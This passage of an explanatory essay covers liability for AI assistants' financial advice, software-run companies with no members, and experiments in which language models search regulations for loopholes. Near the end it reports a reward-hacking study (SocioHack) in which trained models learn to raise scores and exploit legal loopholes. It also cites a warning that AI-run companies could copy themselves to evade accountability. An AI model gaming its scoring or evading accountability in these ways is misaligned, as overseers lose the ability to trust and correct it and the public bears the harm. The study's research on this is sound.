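Suppose a 56-year-old American has $100,000 in an individual retirement account, invested in a mixture of shares and bonds. She tells a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, her age, her salary and her fear that she has saved too little, and asks what to do. The assistant recommends a fund that holds only technology shares, and she moves everything into it. A year later the new fund has fallen by 30 per cent and the old mixture by 5 per cent, so the advice has cost her $25,000. A licensed adviser who had recommended this would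 probably have to compensate her, because few could defend putting all of her savings into one industry so close to retirement.

### Who asks, and what answers they get

Lloyds Banking Group estimated in late 2025 that more than 28 million British adults had used AI to help manage their money, including for budgeting. *The Mills Review* (2026), Sheldon Mills's report for the FCA, reports that about 26 per cent of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice and one in five adults is open to letting AI make decisions for them. Only 9 per cent use a traditional adviser. Many people did not realise that they might have little or no formal redress if an assistant's advice went wrong.

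Americans seem warier, although they were asked about financial companies' use of AI. In a 2025 survey of 4,073 adults for Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance*, 75 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about bias or unfair treatment, and 8 per cent thought current law protected them adequately.

The consumer group Which? tested six AI tools in 2025 with 40 questions on money, law, health and travel, and its experts scored them between 55 and 71 per cent. One question deliberately misstated the annual limit for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not correct the mistake, and that a saver who followed their answers would have broken tax rules. In an earlier test, the economists Christian Fieberg, Lars Hornuf and David Streich asked GPT-4 for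 investment portfolios. The portfolios suited each investor's tolerance for risk, and their past returns matched a professional benchmark, but they barely changed with how long the investor planned to hold them, which would matter to someone close to retirement.

Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to how often an assistant is wrong today. A better model can still give bad advice if the user leaves out something important. When OpenAI launched a financial planning tool in the United States, Nick Eatock, who runs Intelliflo, warned that AI "can only work with what it's given", as Brown reported in *Warnings sounded as OpenAI launches US-based financial planning tool*. Intelliflo sells software to human advisers, so he has a commercial interest. An assistant can ask follow-up questions but does not have to, whereas a licensed adviser must find out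 about a client's circumstances before recommending anything.

### The American definition and its exclusion for publishers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as anyone who is in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The SEC has long counted almost any economic benefit as compensation, so a monthly subscription probably qualifies. It also treats a company as being in the business if it gives specific investment advice more than rarely, and a popular assistant probably recommends funds to thousands of people a day.

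The Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". Christopher Lowe relied on this exclusion when he kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC had revoked his company's registration because of his criminal convictions. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court held that he did not need to register, because his newsletters were disinterested commentary, were offered regularly to the public, and gave every subscriber the same advice. The Court presumed that publishers would stay outside the Act as long as their dealings with subscribers remained "entirely impersonal".

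The assistant's recommendation was personal, since it drew on the woman's age, salary and worries, and nobody else received it. Under the Court's reasoning, its provider looks more like an adviser than a newspaper. The provider's best reply is that the Court was contrasting newsletters with relationships in which a client trusts a particular adviser, and that the provider never offered such a relationship. It would probably also raise a free-speech defence, which three justices in *Lowe* would have accepted. No American court appears to have decided the point.

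Pension law defines an adviser separately. Under a 1975 Labor Department test, someone who advises on retirement savings for a fee has a fiduciary duty to put the saver's interests first only if the advice is individual and regular and both sides understand that it will be a primary basis for the saver's decisions. A single conversation would probably not count as regular. The department adopted a wider test in 2024, but judges in Texas blocked it before it took effect.

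Winning the argument about *Lowe* would do little for the woman. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can sue under the Advisers Act only to cancel their contract and recover their fees. On a $20 monthly subscription, she would recover $240 for the year. The SEC could punish the provider for advising without registration, but the Act gives the woman no claim for the other $24,760.

### The British definition

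Suppose a user in Britain follows an AI assistant's advice to move £100,000 from her personal pension to another company's technology fund. Advising someone to buy or sell a particular investment is a regulated activity there if the adviser does it "by way of business", which Mills explains as continuously and for commercial purposes. Britain excludes some publications and information services, but the exclusion depends on the main purpose of the service as a whole, and giving personal advice does not automatically disqualify it. People use a general assistant mostly for other things, such as drafting emails, so it may fit the British exclusion better than the American one, if a court accepts that a private conversation is an information service.

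In its perimeter report of March 2026, the FCA said that people who ask a general-purpose assistant about money are not receiving regulated advice and have no access to the Financial Ombudsman or to the compensation scheme for failed firms. A model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice probably needs authorisation. Two products could therefore give the same answer to the same question, and only one would need a licence. Fatchett disputes the FCA's position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, but concedes "genuine legal complications". His objection has some force, because the FCA's reason is that general tools are not set up for financial decisions, which describes what the provider intended more than what the user received.

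This definition matters more in Britain than in the United States. If a British saver makes a contract with a licensed firm because of advice from someone who needed a licence and didn't have one, she can ask a court to undo the contract. Russell Adams moved his pension to a licensed company after dealing with an unlicensed Spanish introducer, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal let him undo the contract. If the assistant's answer counted as illegal advice, the woman could try the same against her new pension company. The court can refuse if undoing the contract would be unfair, and a pension company that didn't know she had consulted a chatbot would have a good argument that it would be. The FCA's position protects pension companies as well as AI providers.

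Mills recommended that the FCA review its treatment of general-purpose models within three to six months of his July report. In October the FCA said it would include six of his recommendations in existing work, and it urged providers to explain the limits of what their chatbots offer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). It also ruled out lobbying for new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

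On 24 November the authority published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reported that technology companies could fall under financial regulation as their products become able to arrange borrowing, make payments and take investment decisions for consumers. The assistant's provider would be more likely to need a licence if the assistant had moved the pension itself instead of recommending the move, although the £25,000 loss would be the same.

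### Negligence, Moffatt and disclaimers

Courts are usually reluctant to award negligence damages for financial loss without injury or property damage, but they make an exception for some careless statements. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), Britain's highest court held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it. The claimants still lost, because the bank had given its misleading credit reference "without responsibility". American courts have a similar rule for businesses that carelessly supply false information to guide other people's transactions.

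The best-known chatbot case fits this exception. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not allow claims after travel and refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which a British Columbia tribunal called "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

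*Moffatt v. Air Canada* comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts need not follow it, and the woman's case is harder than Moffatt's. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own rule, which the airline could easily have checked. A fund recommendation is a judgement about an uncertain future, so a fall in the fund's price doesn't prove that it was careless. She would have to persuade a court that the provider owed her a duty of care and that the advice fell below a standard nobody has yet set. The court might compare the assistant with a competent human adviser, or it might consider only whether the provider had tested its model properly.

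Her claim would be closer to Moffatt's if the assistant had got a fact wrong. Americans under 59½ usually pay an extra 10 per cent tax on money they withdraw from a retirement account. If the assistant had told her she could take out the $100,000 without a penalty, the false statement would have cost her $10,000 on top of ordinary income tax.

The tribunal did not expect Air Canada's customers to check one part of the airline's website against another, even though the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. AI providers give much plainer warnings. Their terms usually tell users to verify answers and not to rely on them in place of professional advice. Under *Hedley Byrne*, that is good evidence that the providers took no responsibility. OpenAI's American terms have also capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is more. For a subscriber paying $20 a month, the cap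 is $240, about 1 per cent of this loss.

In Britain, a company that sells a service to consumers cannot use a disclaimer to exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill or to cap its liability below the price, and a court can strike out a cap above the price as unfair. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises a law firm's analysis, reports that courts may scrutinise disclaimers by a company that designed or controlled the system. It also describes California's AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law rules out the argument Air Canada tried, but a claimant still has to prove a duty, a breach of it and a resulting loss.

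### Agency law

A human agent who manages a client's money owes that client loyalty and care, and must pay compensation for breaching those duties. An AI assistant cannot owe these duties because it is not a legal person. Its provider could, but only if the provider had agreed to act on the client's behalf and under the client's control, and it is likely to deny this in its terms of service.

A court has let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software company Workday, whose AI screens job applicants, acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Those employers had handed Workday part of their hiring process, whereas the woman asked a question and then made the decision herself, which is a weaker basis for calling the provider her agent.

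The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the work of Christina Lee, a law professor who calls AI developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent after a user has engaged it. She proposes reworking the duty of loyalty to take account of them. Her proposal would matter most if the provider earned a commission from the technology fund. If the assistant simply misjudged the risk, the woman would have to rely on the duty of care.

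### Product liability and the two European directives

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American courts have been unwilling to treat information as a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The judges thought that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it. They suggested that software which fails to work might be different, and in 2025 a Florida judge treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. Bad investment advice is still more like the ideas in the encyclopedia than a defect in an app's design.

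The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove. Claimants can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data.

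The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a European saver who lost €25,000 in the same way couldn't use it to recover the money, even though she would have a defendant, a product and some help with the evidence. If the loss made her clinically depressed, she could in principle claim for the depression but not for the savings. Maarten Herbosch, another scholar whom The Regulatory Review summarises, would treat substandard training data as a manufacturing defect. That would make a defect easier to establish, but the directive still wouldn't cover her savings.

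In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that could have covered a saver's loss from an AI assistant's financial advice, because it applied to any harm recognised by a country's own negligence law. If the saver proved that a company was at fault, courts could have presumed that the fault led to what its AI system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over financial advice therefore remain subject to 27 sets of national rules.

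### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Insurance matters little to a claim against one of the largest AI companies, which could pay $25,000 itself. It matters more if a small advice firm passes on an assistant's recommendation, because the firm may be unable to pay without it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made available optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. But those policies cover injury, damaged property and a few other harms, and would not normally have paid for a lost pension anyway.

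Professional liability policies cover bad advice, but the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for them that removes claims based on any use of AI. A client of a small firm with this exclusion could win her case and find that the firm cannot pay. By contrast, in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters, for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly.

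### Deception law and disclosures that nobody reads

American federal law and most state laws prohibit deceptive business practices broadly enough to cover AI. The Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A provider that advertised its assistant as equal to a financial adviser would run the same risk. If the provider makes no such claim, a wrong answer is hard to call deceptive, particularly when the terms warn that answers may be wrong. Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025), in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, add that the state laws mostly apply after the harm has happened, because they don't require a company to test or audit its system first.

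Other consumer laws rely on disclosure. A fund company must give investors a document that explains the fund's costs and risks, including the risk of losing money. If the woman asked the assistant to read it for her, the fund company would have met its duty even though no human had seen the warning. Long before AI, it was unsafe to assume that people read such documents. An assistant could read every page and point out that the fund is too risky for her, but at present nothing obliges it to. Christoph Busch, whose work The Regulatory Review also describes, argues that European consumer law should be redesigned to work for both humans and machines.

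The proposed AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would impose legal duties on some AI assistants. It would let people appoint AI agents to act for them on large online platforms and require the agents' providers to register with the FTC. Agents would have to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Users could not waive these duties. A summary of the draft lists personal finance among the uses (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

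The Act would probably not help the woman in this example, because its duties apply to agents that act on a platform, and she took advice and then moved the money herself. Even if an agent had moved it, the bill would not determine how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss. The FTC could seek penalties, possibly for each user affected. The bill was still before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it, and it faces the same January deadline as the CLARITY Act.

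### The case that existing law is enough

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a joint body of four British regulators: the FCA, the competition and consumer authority (CMA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator. In the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that is not official policy, all four agree that existing law applies to AI agents, and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. The law firm Cripps reports that the CMA's guidance likewise makes a business responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the system.

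There are good reasons to rely on existing law. A company cannot escape a rule about an activity by giving the work to software, and *Moffatt* shows that a tribunal can reach the right result with ordinary law. Special rules for AI would need new definitions, and companies could design products to fall just outside them, as lenders did with the four-instalment limit. The financial firms that answered Mills asked for clearer guidance on the existing rules, not different ones. People have also long taken tips from newspapers, friends and internet forums without expecting compensation for losses, and a good assistant is probably better informed than most of these sources.

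If the woman's bank had deployed the assistant, existing British law would answer most of the legal questions in the example. The table compares that case with two others.

| | Her bank's assistant | A specialised advice app with no licence | A general-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a personal fund recommendation regulated advice? | Yes | Probably | No, according to the FCA |
| Who answers for it? | The bank, under financial rules | The app company, which may be breaking the law | The provider, under general contract, negligence and consumer law |
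| Can she complain free to the Ombudsman? | Yes | No | No |
| Main obstacle to recovering £25,000 | Showing that the advice was unsuitable | Getting a small company to pay | Showing that the provider took responsibility for the advice |

In the DRCF's worked example, a retailer's assistant serves the retailer's customers and sells its goods. The DRCF notes that the retailer might need FCA authorisation if the assistant recommended store credit or insurance. With a general-purpose assistant, there is no bank or retailer between the provider and the user, and the woman herself chose to use it for the pension. The provider must still obey the law that applies to it, but that law, as the FCA reads it, does not include the rules on suitable advice. The DRCF can therefore be right that existing law applies even if the woman cannot recover her money.

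Regulators have a reason to tolerate unlicensed advice. Mills estimates that British savers keep £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest. If assistants persuaded people to move a tenth of it to accounts paying two percentage points more, savers would gain £600 million a year, which equals the total loss if 24,000 people each lost £25,000. The tenth and the two points are invented figures, and much of the gain would come out of banks' profits. Still, if a licence requirement led providers to refuse all questions about money, many people would lose useful help, and most of them would never have paid for an adviser.

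Mills points to an option between licensing assistants and leaving them alone. Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can attach rules to a particular activity without requiring full authorisation. Such a rule could make an assistant ask about a user's other savings and planned retirement date before it recommends a fund. The woman would get no compensation unless the government also gave users a right to claim it.

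## A company with no members, run by software

Unlike a company, software is not a legal person. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American statutes already let a program control a company that has no human owners left, although the statutes' drafters had never considered software.

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) described a network of vending machines whose software takes payment in bitcoin, pays people to refill the machines and acts on nobody's behalf. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined an ownerless company in 1986, a corporation that buys back all its own shares. Bitcoin made the idea more practical, because a program could hold bitcoin without a bank account. Bayern published more than eight years before ChatGPT appeared, so his essay is a useful test of how much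 someone can forecast by reading the legal rules early.

### How the argument works

Bayern's argument is about the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, do not have to pay its debts from their own money. Corporations are less suitable for software to run. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the Northwestern University Law Review, finds that current law requires corporations, but not other firms, to have human managers.

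The members of an LLC set its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, this agreement can govern the company's activities and how it conducts them. It could require the company to restock whenever sales reach a certain level, for example. Bayern first argues that it could also require the company to act on whatever a particular program outputs, as long as a court could verify the output.

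In the second step, the last member leaves. Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. A company can lose all its members for ordinary reasons. In Bayern's example, both parents in a family company have died and the children have 30 days to decide whether to join. The act also lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change. These include a court's power to dissolve a company for fraud or illegality, but not the 90-day limit. The agreement could remove the limit, and the company could then continue without members indefinitely. Bayern conceded that the omission might be an oversight.

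The company could still own property and make contracts because it is a separate legal person. If it owned the vending machines the day before its last member left, it still owns them the day after. The program owns nothing, but the agreement gives its decisions legal effect. This avoids the obstacle, described in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, that only a person can be a principal or an agent in agency law.

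If one state allowed companies with no members, they could operate in other states too, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

Bayern later added two variants for states that require companies to have members. Two companies could each be the other's only member. Alternatively, a company could have 1,000 scattered members and require 990 of them to approve any change. If 20 had agreed in advance to vote no, at most 980 could vote yes, so no change could pass. In a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) asked whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

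### LoPucki's warning about crime

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that software could control companies and was alarmed by it. LoPucki predicted that companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Unlike a person running a criminal business, a program cannot be sent to prison. The program would also act under the company's registered name, so trading partners might never learn that no human was in charge.

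LoPucki thought governments would struggle to stop this because states compete for company registrations. If one state required a human controller, a company could register in another or move there. States often do not know who controls the companies they register. In 2021, Congress required companies to report the people who control them, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

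The competition argument has held up better than the prediction about crime. No criminal company of this kind has come to light. A criminal who wants to hide behind a company can already pay someone to pose as its owner, which is simpler than relying on an untested reading of a statute.

### Scherer's objection and Bayern's answer

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, argued in blog posts in 2017 and in the article *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the statutes do not permit a company without members. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), which quotes the main objections.

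Scherer first argued from New York's statute, which defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". He concluded that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". Bayern replied that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a later section of the same statute deals with companies that have lost all their members. Bayern was right that a general definition should not override a specific rule. But a rule that lets an LLC go without members temporarily does not show that it can lawfully do so permanently.

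Scherer also argued that the uniform act is written for LLCs run by either members or managers. Bayern pointed out that the act defines a "member-managed" company as one that is not manager-managed, so a company could qualify without having any members. The wording allows this reading, but the drafters probably defined the term this way because they assumed there would be members.

A third dispute was about what happens when a company dissolves. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York ruling that dissolution means a company's "utter extinction". Bayern noted that the state's highest court reversed that ruling a year later. A dissolved company can now hold assets and bring lawsuits while it winds up its affairs, which may take years. This corrects Scherer's account but gives a program little freedom, because winding up is meant to end the business and the uniform act lets the last member's legal representative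 take charge of the process.

Scherer's best argument was that judges would reject such an odd result even if the wording allowed it. Bayern answered with a hypothetical in which a robot's memberless company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours sue after discovering that a robot controls the company. Bayern asked what a court could sensibly do, since returning the house to the seller might leave the seller with both the house and the $350,000. The neighbours have also lost nothing. Lawyers once thought companies with a single owner were as strange as a company with no members.

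The example is convincing for a harmless company, but a real case would more likely be brought by someone the company had injured and could not pay. The judge would then have a strong reason to find the arrangement invalid, or to look for the person who set it up.

### Which reading fits which statute

The answer depends on the state. The table gives the better reading of each statute as Bayern and Scherer discuss it. The Nevada entry comes from *NRS 86.491*.

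| Statute | What happens when no member remains | Better reading |
|---|---|---|
| Revised uniform act | The company dissolves after 90 days, unless its agreement provides otherwise | Bayern's |
| New York | The company dissolves, with exceptions that let it continue | Scherer's |
| Virginia | A company can start without members, and Bayern finds no default deadline for replacing the last one | Leans towards Bayern's |
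| Nevada | If a sole member dies, membership may pass to the heirs, unless the company's documents provide otherwise | Unclear if the member leaves voluntarily |

Bayern's case is strongest under the uniform act, because an official comment on the 2013 version describes nearly all the dissolution rules, including the 90-day limit, as defaults that an agreement can change. Under New York's statute, a company without members generally dissolves, and the exceptions mainly give someone time to take over the membership. Virginia's provision is weaker support than it looks, because lawyers mainly use it for "shelf" companies, which they form in advance and keep until a client needs one. North Carolina and Minnesota also allow for a company that has not yet acquired its first member.

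Scherer can therefore be right about New York while Bayern is right about the uniform act, and given the last step of Bayern's argument, that would be enough to support his conclusion. No court appears to have ruled on a memberless company run by software, so Bayern's reading of the uniform act is still a prediction about what judges would do.

### Blockchain companies and bans on AI personhood

States have since passed laws on two related subjects. The first is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group that makes decisions by voting with crypto tokens and carries them out with software on a blockchain. In 2018 Vermont allowed companies to govern themselves partly or wholly through blockchain technology. In 2021 Wyoming let a DAO register as an LLC, managed either by its members or by an algorithm. In 2024 Wyoming added a separate legal form for nonprofit groups with at least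 100 members.

These laws were written for groups of people, not for a memberless company like Bayern's, but they might let an AI system become a member. *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes how Brooklyn Law School students considered whether an AI could be a Wyoming DAO's managing member or hold a membership interest. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, an online essay, discusses what would happen if AI systems held most of the votes. A company could then have many members on paper but no human in control.

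The second group of laws denies legal personhood to AI. Idaho passed one in 2022 and Utah in 2024. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the California Law Review, examines the reasons behind them. Supporters fear that companies would use AI personhood to avoid paying for harm. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, lists protecting AI companies from liability first among the likely effects of AI personhood.

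These bans would probably miss Bayern's company, because it does not depend on the software being a legal person. The legal person is the LLC, and Idaho and Utah recognise LLCs, as every other state does. Utah has even passed a DAO law. Making the 90-day limit mandatory would be a more direct remedy, but it would affect only companies formed in the state that changed its law.

### Delaware's proposal

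Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, is considering a type of company that an AI agent would openly manage. Spotlight Delaware reported in June 2026 that a state committee had proposed a test programme. The draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Each AIC would need exactly one member, a human or a Delaware business, to supply its capital. A committee would approve each company, and the programme would end after 30 months.

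The draft closes several gaps that Bayern described. One AIC could not be the member of another, which prevents the simplest form of cross-ownership. If the company lost its AI manager, the member would have to run it and appoint a new agent within 30 days. The draft also presumes that an AI agent intended its actions and their foreseeable consequences. Bayern had left open whether fraud, which requires intent, would be too hard to prove against a company with no humans in it. But an ordinary Delaware LLC could be the member, so there might still be several companies between the AIC and the nearest human.

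The draft may also contradict itself. One section protects the member from the company's debts. Another requires the member to keep the company adequately capitalised, meaning that its assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount, and creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $50,000, the company's only asset is $60,000 in cash, and a court awards $200,000 against it. The company would then need more than $250,000 in assets, so the member would apparently have to add more than $190,000. Read this way, the second section removes most of the protection in the first. If the legislature prefers the first section, the injured person could be left with $60,000.

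Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that AI-run businesses will move offshore if the United States does not offer them an accountable legal form. John Nay founded Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. LoPucki worried about the same competition between jurisdictions, but Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez treat it as a reason to adopt the new form. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, pointed out that the people promoting the plan were the official who would run the programme and the founder of the firm building it.

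Suing an AI-run company is also of limited use if its software can keep running elsewhere. Two researchers have warned that such companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves (Markovic 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). Arbel (2026) proposes companies that AIs run but humans own, so that every action has an identifiable owner. The untested theory is that AIs controlling a company's money and computing power would have reason to share them only with AIs that had the same goals, which would make the company behave consistently enough for lawsuits to influence it.

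In October, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer asked Delaware's governor for documents on the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November.

### Has anyone used the opening?

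No one has confirmed a case of a memberless company run by software since 2014. That is weak evidence that none exists, because operating agreements are private and a state would not necessarily learn that a company's last member had left. But if such companies had become common, there would probably have been at least one lawsuit involving them.

Software has attracted wealth without a legal entity of its own. Truth Terminal was a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, ran on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and admirers later sent it crypto tokens worth far more. News reports called it an AI millionaire. But software cannot own property, so the tokens legally belonged to Ayrey, who controlled the wallet, or to any organisation he set up to hold them.

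AI agents have also begun to run shops, much as Bayern imagined. Quinn describes Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set prices and hired staff since April 2026. Its founders wanted to see how much of a shop an AI could manage and did not need an ownerless company for that. An ordinary LLC with a human member can delegate just as much to software, and the member can step in when something goes wrong.

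### Why the gap stayed empty

Lack of capable software is part of the explanation, but Bayern pointed out that a simple program would be enough for some businesses. The larger reason is that nobody profits from removing the last member. Suppose the vending machines earn $50,000 a year. A founder who stays on as the only member can collect that money and is already protected from the company's debts. Leaving would mean giving up the $50,000 for almost nothing in return because, as Bayern noted, an LLC does not protect people from liability for their own carelessness in designing the software.

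Some founders might not care about profit. Bayern mentioned people who would enjoy the technical challenge and customers who would pay to start a cheap service with no owner. These motives produced Bitcoin, but they're much weaker than the profit motive that drew companies into card fees and stablecoin rewards.

Banking law is another obstacle, even if company statutes permit a memberless LLC. Since 2018, rules against money laundering have generally required American banks to identify at least one person who controls a company before opening its first account. Software can pay in stablecoins instead, but a company without a bank account would struggle to rent a shop, pay wages or do most other ordinary business.

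Bayern's work shows that a careful reader of the law can find a gap years before anyone uses it. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he was still confident that such companies were already possible and would be hard to prevent. He may be right, but this was a claim about what the law allowed, not a prediction that anyone would want to use it. An analyst in 2014 who had asked who would collect the profits and which bank would open the account could have predicted that the gap would go unused for some time.

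The gap may not stay empty, since money market funds also filled theirs only once conditions made them profitable. Cheaper and more reliable agents could make a memberless company easier to run, but they would not give its founder a reason to leave. If Delaware's bill passed, the founder would have even less reason to leave, because an AI could lawfully manage the company while its owner kept the profits.

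## Experiments in which AI searches laws for loopholes

Bayern found the memberless company by reading statutes closely, which takes legal training and a lot of time. Language models can read far more law than any person can, and several research groups have tested whether they can also find loopholes in it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier has long predicted that AI systems will find loopholes in laws. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes his thought experiment in which an AI receives the world's financial information and all its laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier guessed that this was not far off, and that some of the results would be too complicated for people to understand, so they would never notice them.

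Schneier has since based the prediction on how well models find flaws in software. Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and Mozilla used it to find 271 of them in the Firefox browser. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier argues that a tax code is also a set of rules with inputs and outputs, so the same skills should uncover many new tax loopholes. He is confident that the big investment banks are already searching for them in secret, but offers no evidence.

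A legal loophole is harder to test than a flaw in a browser because a judge can refuse to read a statute literally, while a computer runs a faulty program exactly as written. Claiming that a loophole exists therefore partly means predicting how judges will rule, as the dispute between Bayern and Scherer showed.

### Rewarding a model for good results

In the largest experiment, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to do well under a set of regulations would find the loopholes by itself. They started from a known problem in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, is scored on each attempt, and gradually learns to produce more of whatever scored well. Models often learn to raise the score without doing what their trainers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu, Mou and colleagues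 observed that regulations resemble scoring systems because they set measurable targets, thresholds and exceptions but leave much of their purpose unwritten.

The SocioHack test consists of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real rules, such as those on drug patents, airline tickets and share sales by company insiders, whose loopholes regulators or courts later closed. The researchers removed the fixes and kept them as an answer key. For another 20, a language model wrote a rule system around a planted loophole and people checked the result. The last 20 move those planted loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, but keep the rules' structure.

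The model receives the rules, its role and the scoring criteria, but no instruction to look for a loophole. It writes six plans, and a second AI system predicts each plan's outcome and scores the plan. A plan that breaks a rule gets no points. A lawful plan gets half a point, or a full point if it beats the best score so far, plus up to one more point for its rank among the six.

Suppose the best score so far is 100, two plans break the rules, and the other four score 80, 90, 120 and 150. Those four earn rewards of about 0.5, 0.83, 1.67 and 2, and the average over all six plans is 0.83. Training then makes plans like the last two more likely and the rule-breaking ones less likely. The system also adds a rule against each successful loophole to the list, so the model has to find another in the next round. Ten rounds produce 60 plans.

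For each real amendment in the answer key, an AI judge decided whether any plan exploited the weakness that the amendment later fixed. The table compares training with three other ways of producing 60 plans.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the scores | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Untrained model writes all 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
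| Untrained model sees the new rules each round | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Untrained model combines and varies its best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

On the real rules, 90.85 per cent of the loopholes the trained model found matched a real amendment, compared with 79 to 84 per cent for the other methods. Four smaller or differently built models, trained in the same way, recovered 46 to 52 per cent of the amendments.

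The headline figure depends on counting matches generously. In the airline example, one plan matched nine of the ten real amendments because it listed many money-saving tactics together. A plan that broad earns a high score without showing that the model understood any one weakness well. The AI judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, but it sometimes credited a plan that merely did what the amendment required.

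Training also accounted for only 7.5 percentage points of the headline figure, because the untrained model recovered almost 54 per cent of the real amendments just by writing 60 plans.

Liu and colleagues also report that 12.8 per cent of the distinct strategies found under the real rules matched no amendment. They treat this share as a measure of novelty, but they count unmatched strategies as misses when calculating precision. Some of these strategies may be real loopholes that regulators have not noticed, and others may be mistakes. Only a lawyer's review could tell which are which, as they acknowledge by calling such output hypotheses rather than legal advice.

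### Refusals, self-criticism and penalties

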